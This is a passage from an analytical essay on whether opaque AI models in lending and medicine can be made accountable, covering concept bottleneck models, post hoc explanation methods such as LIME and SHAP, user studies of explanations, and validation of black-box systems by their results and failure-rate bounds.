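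$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy from true concepts},\ 0)$$

If the true concepts allow at most 85% accuracy and a model reaches 90%, it must be getting information from somewhere else. But this measure misses some cases, because a mediocre model can leak and still score below 85%. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* describes another test, which checks whether the model's scores for concepts that should be irrelevant to the task still predict the answer. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) propose a measure based on information theory, but they tested it mainly on synthetic data.

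A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model, and one had almost no measured leakage because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. The comparison used a single training run, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, a regulator who required only low leakage could approve a model whose concepts play no part in its predictions.

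It is also unclear whether models detect concepts in the way people expect. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post hoc explanation methods to examine what the concept scores depended on, and found that the scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. That finding is only as reliable as the explanation methods behind it. Concept models are supposed to make such methods unnecessary, so needing them to check the concepts is awkward.

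Developers can reduce leakage by training the second model on the true concepts instead of the first model's scores, so that it cannot learn to use extra information encoded in those scores. In the bird task, Koh and colleagues' system misidentified 24.0% of images when trained this way, about four percentage points more than when they trained both models together. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a different method, which discourages each internal representation from storing anything beyond its own concept by training it to be predictable from that concept.

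A list of concepts is often incomplete, so Koh and colleagues consider adding a direct path from the image to the prediction. But if a doctor deletes a bone spur from the list, the spur may still affect the prediction through that path. The opaque correction to a scorecard has the same drawback.

### Whether people's corrections improve the output

Much of the appeal of concept models is that an expert can correct a wrong concept and get a better prediction. This works well in simulations. When Koh and colleagues replaced just two of the knee model's concept scores with the recorded values, its typical error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that adjusting concepts to match the labels raised accuracy on birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. However, these corrections came from the datasets' labels. Real users make mistakes and may not notice errors.

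Even a correct change can make a leaky model worse, because it overwrites hidden information the model was using. Koh and colleagues found that error rose slightly when they corrected a version they had trained mainly for final accuracy.

Studies with real users have found smaller benefits. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 people with expertise in dermatology to diagnose skin conditions with a concept model's help. Seven of them made 93 changes to concept scores, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Those who made changes were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, a difference too small to be meaningful in a group this size.

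Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack with a model's advice. Players who could see the concepts, such as the total of their cards, chose better moves than players who saw only the advice. Changing the concepts did not significantly improve their choices further, but it did make players agree with the model more often, which the researchers interpret as a sign of over-trust.

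*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger experiments, with 705 participants. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about 80% of them. The table shows how often participants were right with each level of help.

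| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that participants can change | 83% | 83% |

The differences between the three kinds of help are not statistically significant in either task. But seeing the concepts did help with emails that the model got wrong. Participants who saw the concepts judged 68% of these emails correctly, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. That is a benefit for anyone who has to decide when to overrule a system, although those participants couldn't change anything.

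Changing concepts was associated with better results only for sparrows. Participants were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Bogani and colleagues suggest this is because people can see whether a bird has a striped chest, but judging whether an email conveys "time pressure" is more a matter of opinion. The sparrow task was also less familiar, so participants had more reason to use the model.

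The participants who made changes may have been more motivated, which would exaggerate the benefit. The researchers doubt that this explains the whole benefit, because leaving out people who never changed a concept improved the results for sparrows but not for emails.

In both tasks, about a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Participants corrected only 22% of the model's wrong concepts in the email task and 33% in the sparrow task. An organisation that relies on staff to correct concepts should therefore measure how many errors they catch. The researchers recruited these participants online, so trained staff might do much better or worse.

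### An opaque challenger behind an interpretable model

An opaque model can also be useful without deciding anything. Some banks and insurers train an opaque "challenger" on the same data as the interpretable model they use for customers, according to *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

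The challenger's accuracy gives the organisation a benchmark, which is the role Rudin accepts for black boxes, and the challenger can also help analysts find useful features. Suppose a lender's challenger is much more accurate than its scorecard for people with irregular incomes. Analysts find that debt is a stronger warning sign for these applicants than for others, so they add a line to the scorecard that takes points off for irregular income combined with debt. They then test the new scorecard on held-out loans. If it closes most of the accuracy gap, the lender gets much of the challenger's accuracy from a model its staff can read.

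Only the scorecard then affects customers, and the lender can explain all of its arithmetic. The lender can explain a refusal even if it never learns why the challenger performed better. The analysts can also reject bad suggestions. For example, a doctor who saw the asthma rule proposed as a new line in a scorecard would probably object.

This safeguard fails if people cannot interpret the feature itself. A challenger model might combine 40 variables into one number that predicts default well. If the lender adds that number to the scorecard as "factor 7", the scorecard is still short, but the lender's staff can no longer say what the applicant did to lose points. The ICO expects organisations to justify such features and record what they represent.

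Staff can also let the opaque model influence decisions. If loan officers see both the scorecard's estimate and the challenger's, they may refuse an applicant because of the challenger's estimate but give the scorecard's reasons. The lender's explanation would then leave out the actual reason for the refusal.

### Explaining the part and explaining the whole

An explainable layer makes a whole decision explainable only if the opaque part can't change the outcome, or if people can check what the opaque part contributes. The opaque part can't change the outcome in a well-run challenger setup, in a capped correction when the applicant's score is far enough from the threshold, or in a routing system when a rule covers the case. In the remaining cases, it can determine the outcome, however simple the readable part is.

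Concept models can sometimes meet the second requirement. A doctor can look at an X-ray to check whether a bone spur is there without knowing how the network found it. For her to follow the whole decision, the second step must also be readable and the concept scores must not carry hidden information. The knee system doesn't meet these conditions because its second step is a neural network. The eye-scan system doesn't meet them either. Both systems explain more than an ordinary network would, but they don't fully explain their recommendations.

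An organisation that wants credit for using a combined system should have to report how many decisions the opaque part could have changed, with separate figures for favourable and unfavourable outcomes. If a lender uses a scorecard with an opaque correction, it can easily estimate this by setting the correction to zero and counting the applicants whose result changes. If 300 of last year's 1,000 refusals would have been approvals without the correction, the scorecard cannot explain those 300, and the lender needs some other justification for them.

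## Explanations computed after training

When a readable scorecard can't account for a refusal, the explanation-tool condition would let a lender use a separate method to explain the opaque model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) describes guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that suggests such a condition, under which insurers could deploy complex AI systems only with tools such as LIME or Shapley values. The condition protects people only if the tools describe the model correctly and lead to better decisions.

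### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one output by fitting a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. Suppose a neural network has sorted a message into one of two topics. LIME makes thousands of copies of the message, each with some words removed at random, and runs the network on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the network's outputs from the words present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The words with the largest coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses

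$$\arg\min_{g \in G}\ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the opaque model, *g* is a candidate simple model and π<sub>x</sub> is the weight given to copies close to the case *x*. The first term measures how far the outputs of *f* and *g* differ on the weighted copies, and Ω penalises complexity. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues simply forbade explanations longer than a fixed number of words.

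For images, LIME greys out patches instead of removing words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that patches can't explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches will reveal the reason, because all of them have the tone. A linear model will also fail if the network's behaviour is highly irregular even for inputs similar to the one being explained. Users can at least detect this second problem by checking how well the linear model predicts the network's outputs on the altered copies.

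### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which divides an output among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP adds the features one at a time and records how much the output changes when each one joins. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The credit for feature *i* is

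$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v(S)* is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known.

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default from two features, A and B. Its output is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.8 with both.

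| Order | A adds | B adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A first, then B | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B first, then A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.8 and 0.2. But removing A would lower the output from 0.8 to 0.3, a drop of 0.5, so A's 0.4 is not the effect of removing it. The features raise the risk by an extra 0.2 when they occur together, and SHAP splits that amount evenly between them.

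Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive credits with three properties. The credits must add up to the output, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before with every combination of other features. The proof doesn't define "missing". A network needs a value for every input, so the software has to fill in the missing ones. It often treats the features as independent, which can produce impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The alternative is to fill in only values that are plausible given the known ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which that version gave large credits to features the model ignored.

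Exact SHAP values also take a lot of computation. Twenty features form more than a million subsets, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

### Counterfactuals

To find a counterfactual, such as the lower debt that would have reversed a borrower's refusal, software searches for the smallest change to the case that alters the result:

$$\arg\min_{z}\ d(x, z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(z) \neq f(x)$$

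where *d* measures how far the changed case *z* is from the original *x*. Anyone with access to the model can check the answer by running the altered application.

To find the smallest change, the lender has to decide whether £5,000 more income is a bigger change than two more years in a job, and a different scale can yield a different counterfactual. A counterfactual is also true only if everything else stays the same. An applicant who raises her income by changing employers might lose points for being new to the job, and the lender might have replaced the model by then.

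### How well explanations match the model

Rudin's objection that a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model applies most clearly to explanations of a whole model. Rudin points out that if an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and a borrower has no way of knowing whether hers is one of them. LIME's linear model, by contrast, needs to match the network only near one case, so it could be accurate there and still be useless as a replacement.

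Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME is accurate in this narrower sense. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews, and restricted them so that each prediction used at most ten words. They could read these models, so they knew which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of them on average. This is encouraging, but these models needed no explanation. Nobody has a list of the true reasons for a large network's predictions, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

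An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the US data she has worked with, so a second model that used race could imitate the first quite well. If the second model were used to explain the first, a defendant would be told that the prediction was due to his race, although the original model never used it. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

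For an auditor, an explanation that omits a feature the model uses is worse than one that includes a feature the model doesn't use. The omission can be accidental, as when an explanation lists only the top few features, or deliberate. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research showing that people can manipulate black box models so that the explanations mislead. An organisation that must produce acceptable explanations to keep its model has a motive to do this. A regulator should therefore be able to run its own inputs through the model.

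Some explanations are accurate but give almost no information. Rudin shows two saliency maps of a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". They look nearly identical because both mostly mark the edges in the picture. A doctor who saw only the map for the system's chosen diagnosis might find it convincing without realising that the map for a wrong diagnosis would look the same.

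### Instability and disagreement

LIME removes words at random, so two runs on the same message can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. A lender can check for this variation by running LIME several times, and can reduce it by generating more altered copies of the message in each run.

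Explanations can also differ sharply between two nearly identical applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list this as a limitation, but a faithful explanation should differ if the model itself treats the two applicants differently. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a proof by Fokkema and others that attribution methods whose results always vary smoothly can give wrong advice near a decision boundary, where the right direction of change may switch. If a regulator required explanations to be stable, some of them would therefore be wrong.

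Different methods can disagree about the same output because they measure different things. Suppose a model estimates the chance of repayment from one feature, the number of credit accounts. It gives 0.8 for five accounts, 0.7 for six and 0.6 for seven, and its average over all applicants is 0.5. For a woman with six accounts, SHAP assigns the accounts +0.2, because her estimate is 0.2 above the average. A line fitted to the model's estimates for applicants close to her falls by 0.1 per account. Both results are correct, but only the second shows that opening another account would lower her estimate. The first might lead her to open one.

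Even methods that produce the same kind of credits can disagree. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual settings don't produce Shapley values. SHAP can also differ from Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline case to the real one. Its result depends on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a published example in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagree and it isn't clear which is right.

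People often choose an explanation method for convenience. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 70.6% had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 such techniques. About half chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. Almost a quarter either never checked whether their explanations were faithful or assumed they were. A lender free to choose among methods could also pick the one that gave the least embarrassing reasons for its decisions.

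### The impossibility results

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that part of the problem can't be fixed by better software. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credits it gives to features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, each feature gets the credit it would get alone.

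The credit-accounts model shows why this is a problem. The woman's +0.2 depends on the average of 0.5, which comes mostly from applicants unlike her. If the model gave those applicants much higher estimates and the average rose to 0.9, her credit would become −0.2, even though its estimates for people with five, six or seven accounts had not changed. The proof similarly holds a model fixed near one case and alters it elsewhere until the credit takes any desired value. The same credit is therefore compatible with a model that rises, falls or stays flat near the case, and a credit of zero does not show that the model ignores a feature.

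Suppose an analyst uses the credits to decide whether an output depends on a feature. Sensitivity is the chance that she detects the dependence when it exists, and specificity is the chance that she clears the model when it doesn't. Taking the worst case over all the models she might face, the theorem says

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If she detects 80% of real dependences, she must also report a dependence in at least 80% of the cases where there is none, which is no better than guessing at random.

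The theorem assumes that the model could be any member of a rich class, which includes ordinary neural networks of moderate size. It doesn't apply if the analyst knows, for example, that the model is linear. It also concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used the credits to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and two methods based on the network's local slope sometimes did much better on tables, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The image result is less informative, because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature and few people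 would try to interpret a single pixel.

They recommend asking the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near a case, an analyst can change it at random within a range δ, run the model *n* times and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than a known rate *L*, this method never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

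With δ at 5%, ε at 1% and *L* at 1, five runs detect the dependence about 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for 90% sensitivity. The value of *L* may also be unknown for a real network. Still, a lender can use a few runs, without SHAP, to check whether its model responds to postcode near a particular applicant. A counterfactual also tests the model directly, so the theorem doesn't affect it.

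### Experiments on whether people catch mistakes

Even a perfectly faithful account of a model may not help people use it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some participants saw the model's formula. The simplest formula added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a constant.

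In the first experiment, participants who saw this two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow the model's predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model priced it far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

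The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, except among participants who saw a message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment.

These participants were laypeople doing one task with a linear model, and trained staff might behave differently. They also saw the model's formula, not the output of LIME or SHAP. The result is therefore at least as much of a problem for defenders of interpretable models, since a formula describes its model exactly. In the email experiment by Bogani and colleagues, seeing a model's concepts did help people notice wrong answers, so the effect seems to depend on the task and on how the information is presented.

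Trials with medical images have mostly found that the AI's prediction helps and the explanation adds little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant. A study of this size could miss a small benefit, and other kinds of explanation might work better. But there isn't much good evidence to contradict the result, because the review rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

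Two of the other seven measured understanding and trust instead. In one, 118 people without medical expertise understood counterfactuals better than LIME and another attribution method, and trusted them more. In the other, a survey, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for understandability and trust. A hospital shouldn't take such ratings as evidence of safety, because people can trust an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions.

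Explanations would be most valuable when a system is systematically wrong. *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), who deliberately biased an AI system against groups such as elderly and obese patients. Clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when they used it. To prevent this, an explanation would have to reveal the bias in the case at hand and lead the clinician to overrule the system.

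### The case against explanations for users

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object to using post hoc explanations to win users' trust. Extending Rudin's objection, they argue that such an explanation is either unfaithful to the model or of unknown faithfulness. They distinguish trust, which can come from familiarity, from reliance based on consistent results that people can check. On this view, a doctor should rely on a system because experts have tested its predictions, whether or not it comes with an explanation. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who criticised the use of explanations in medicine in 2021, is among the many contributors to this broader critique.

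The argument about faithfulness is too sweeping, since a lender can check whether a counterfactual holds and how closely LIME fits the model near one applicant. But the results with neurosurgeons support the practical advice, because the predictions helped them and the maps had no clear benefit.

Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging, and the evidence for this is better. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, a classifier sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94.0% of held-out posts correctly, compared with 88.6% for a version trained on cleaned data. On web pages collected separately, the first classifier scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favoured the worse one. LIME showed that the first classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in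 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. Online participants with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better classifier after they saw LIME explanations for a handful of posts.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its training set stood in snow, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No control group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the students might have noticed the snow anyway. The fault was also obvious, and nearly half of the students had suspected it from the start.

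Practitioners are also fairly positive. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% said explanation methods had helped significantly and 32.4% said moderately, although the respondents had chosen to use these methods.

These results are compatible with SHAP's poor performance in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, because a developer can test an explanation before relying on it. If LIME highlights snow, she can edit the snow out of the picture and run the classifier again. A wrong explanation wastes a little of her time, but a fault that no explanation reveals stays in the model. Developers should therefore use explanations to identify possible faults, then test for them, and a regulator shouldn't accept a set of harmless-looking explanations as proof that a model has no faults.

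### What would count as good enough

Finding faults before deployment has the most support of the three purposes. A condition requiring explanation tools could oblige the lender to examine explanations for a varied sample of cases, especially those the model got wrong, and to test every suspicious feature by changing it and rerunning the model. A regulator would learn more from the record of those tests than from the explanations.

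Counterfactuals are the best of the three methods for applicants who want to contest a refusal, mainly because the lender can verify them. SHAP values are a poor basis for advice, as the example of the woman with six accounts shows. The lender should check each counterfactual against the live model before sending it, and should offer several that the applicant could act on. Even then, the woman wouldn't learn whether the model gave her debts the right weight.

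The evidence for explanations is weakest when they are used to help staff judge individual outputs. A lender that wants to count explanations as a safeguard for this purpose should have to test them on its own staff. It could take past loans with known outcomes, include many that the network got wrong, and give half of its loan officers only the network's recommendation and the other half the recommendation with an explanation. If the second group doesn't catch more of the errors, the explanations aren't working as a safeguard, even if the officers like them.

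## Validating an opaque system by its results

The neurosurgeons who read brain scans did better with an AI system's predictions, but its explanations brought no measurable further improvement. A hospital might therefore judge a system only by how often it is right and how patients fare, without asking why it gives an output. Rodu and Baiocchi (2023), in *When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate*, call this "outcome reasoning". They say it is the main way people judge whether a black box works well, but that it doesn't suit a large class of prediction problems. The compensating-safeguards condition relies heavily on outcome reasoning, so an organisation using the condition needs to know whether outcome reasoning suits its own problem.

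### The comparison with medicines

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for judging medical AI by its results. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes his examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which stabilises mood for reasons that are still uncertain. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) restates the argument: doctors know from good clinical studies that a drug has a particular effect when given to a certain group of patients in certain circumstances, and an AI system with equally good studies behind it would deserve the same confidence.

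Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that this was false.

A defender of this view can argue that the pneumonia model's asthma rule was accurate, since patients with asthma did die less often under the care they were then getting. The model would have been dangerous only if used to decide whom to send home, and nobody had tested it for that decision. The remedy would be to approve a system only for the specific decision for which it has been shown to work, much as regulators approve a drug for specific illnesses. But testing the pneumonia model on discharge decisions would have meant sending some patients with asthma home. The team found the fault by reading the model, which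 put no one at risk.

The comparison also fails because aspirin's mechanism is constant, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new information, as Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. A trial of a program therefore applies only to the version tested, while an old trial of aspirin still applies to the tablets on sale today. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) objects that drugs are the wrong comparison for complex tools. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone who knows how the machine works can control some of the ways it fails.

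### Reliability as a reason for belief

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the argument a philosophical basis, called computational reliabilism. Suppose an opaque system calculates chemotherapy doses. On this view, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They don't need to follow the calculation. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools can supply the justification, because these tools are algorithms too, and staff would need a reason to believe their explanations.

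They take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- comparison of the outputs with known solutions and experimental data
- checks on whether a result depends on some quirk of the model
- the record of successes and failures in building and using such systems
- the judgement of experts

Even a reliable output doesn't settle what to do. In one example, an algorithm predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the prediction and still disagree about how much unnecessary treatment is acceptable.

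A more serious difficulty is that a system is reliable only in some places and at some times. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that learns to treat doubtful scans as serious cancer when the patient lives near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still applies the old pattern. Surgeons then remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and nobody notices the mistake because the patients survive.

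Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can reveal this kind of overtreatment. That may be too strong, since someone who could read the model might notice the postcode and ask whether the factory was still open. But the case shows that a good record can hide a fault when the outcome looks the same whether the system was right or wrong.

### The opaque surgeon

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural-network research, told people to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. On those figures, a ban would leave ten more patients in every hundred uncured, which is a serious harm to accept for the sake of the strict condition. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to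 save lives*, he makes the related point that people can't explain how they recognise things like a handwritten number either.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022) that the answer depends on where the success rates come from, because the most difficult cases may go to the human. With invented figures for 1,000 patients each, the effect can be large enough to reverse the ranking:

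| | AI surgeon | Human surgeon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy cases cured | 855 of 900 (95%) | 490 of 500 (98%) |
| Hard cases cured | 45 of 100 (45%) | 310 of 500 (62%) |
| All cases cured | 90% | 80% |

Here the human surgeon is better at both kinds of case, so anyone who chose the AI surgeon for its higher overall cure rate would have chosen wrongly. Randomly assigning patients to surgeons removes the problem. If the AI still cured 90% of patients in a large randomised trial and the human cured 80%, most patients would have good reason to choose the AI.

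Mayo's other objection is that a human who meets an anomalous case can abandon the usual procedure and avert a disaster. This is harder to answer with a trial, because a trial shows this advantage only if such cases occur in it. She adds that people and machines often do well together, an option that Hinton's question leaves out.

Outside medicine, the case for black boxes can be easier to make. A materials scientist may spend days tracing the outlines of objects in microscope images. A network that does this saves a lot of work, and a few wrong pixels do little harm. A black box can also prompt research. One network trained on photographs of the retina could tell men from women, a difference nobody had noticed in retinas before, and scientists then investigated it by other means. These uses are safe because the user can see how much harm a mistake does and is usually the one harmed. When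 a lender mistakenly refuses a loan, it loses a little profit, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house.

### What a validation has to include

Before a hospital can rely on a system's results, it has to settle on one version of the system. If the developer retrains the system after the trial, the hospital needs new tests to show that it hasn't become worse, including for groups of patients too small to have much effect on the average.

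The test data should come from sources that supplied none of the training data. The classifier that sorted posts about Christianity and atheism, for example, did far worse on web pages collected separately than on held-out posts from its original source. Someone other than the developer should choose the outside data, because a developer could choose data that favors the system.

Evaluators also have to compare the system's performance with what would happen without it. In a hospital, the comparison is usually with doctors working as they do now, including any simple score they already use. A system that finds 80% of cases doesn't improve detection if the doctors already find the same ones.

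Results for subgroups matter because a system with high average accuracy can still perform poorly for some patients. If a system is right for 95% of the 900 white patients in a test and 70% of the 100 Black patients, its overall accuracy is 92.5%. The hospital should decide in advance which groups to examine and make sure the test includes enough patients from each to give a meaningful result.

Finally, an accurate output may not help anyone. Doctors may ignore correct alerts because there are too many of them, or follow wrong ones. A slightly less accurate model could therefore do patients more good if its users were better at recognising its mistakes. Measuring accuracy on stored records can't show how doctors will respond to a model's outputs. Babic and colleagues, in a 2021 article that Mayo quotes, want regulators to ask how a system performs "in the hands of its intended users", and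 they call for clinical trials of at least some higher-risk devices.

Some outcomes never become known. A lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. An opaque model that wrongly refuses everyone with an unusual work history could have an excellent record on the loans it approves. To find the error, the lender would have to approve some of these applicants anyway and wait, perhaps for years, to see whether they repaid.

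### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability *p*, and the cases are independent. It passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Running 3,000 tests without a failure supports a claim that the system fails at most once in 1,000 cases. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million cases, the organisation needs about 3 million tests without a failure. The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, but the tests can't show that.

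A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. After one failure in 3,000 tests, the organisation can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6 per 1,000. It would need about 4,700 tests in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1 per 1,000. The bound is also weaker for subgroups, because they contain fewer cases. If 60 of the 3,000 test patients have kidney disease and the system makes no errors on them, that shows only that its failure rate for such patients is no more than 5%. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so ten scans from each of 300 patients provide much less evidence than one scan from each of 3,000 patients.

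Common errors are much easier to measure than rare ones. If a model is wrong about 10% of the time, 1,000 independent cases are enough to estimate its error rate to within about two percentage points. Most of the systems discussed so far, including COMPAS and credit scores, make errors often enough for this. The number of cases required by the formula becomes a serious obstacle when one failure can kill and the acceptable failure rate is tiny.

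*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a company would need about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur and the company wants to estimate the rate to within 20%, it would need about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

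Injuries and crashes are more frequent than deaths, so a company can measure them with far fewer miles. By Kalra and Paddock's method, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to test the injury rate. However, a car that has fewer minor crashes might still have more fatal ones, because different faults can cause them. Operators of driverless taxis can now accumulate the mileage needed to measure deaths, but only gradually, after the cars are in use. They also update the software during that time, and must judge how far the miles driven by an old version count as evidence about the new one.

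### When the cases change

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use. Mayo quotes the statistician Leo Breiman as saying that the theory behind judging algorithms by their predictions assumes only that the cases are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. That assumption fails under distribution shift, when the cases in use come from a different distribution than the test cases.

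The mix of cases can shift while the system stays the same. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of ordinary cases and 10% of unusual ones. If 1% of the test cases are unusual, its overall failure rate is about 0.2%. If a hospital with a different population has 20% unusual cases, the rate becomes

$$0.8 \times 0.1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.08\%$$

which is more than ten times as high. A larger test at the original hospital would measure the 0.2% more precisely and say nothing about the second hospital. If the hospital knows which cases are unusual, it can at least recalculate the rate for its own mix of patients.

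The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also shift, as it did when the imaginary factory closed. Patients' records might look the same as before, so monitoring the inputs would not reveal the shift. The hospital has to keep comparing predictions with outcomes, and some patients will have suffered before a change shows up in the figures.

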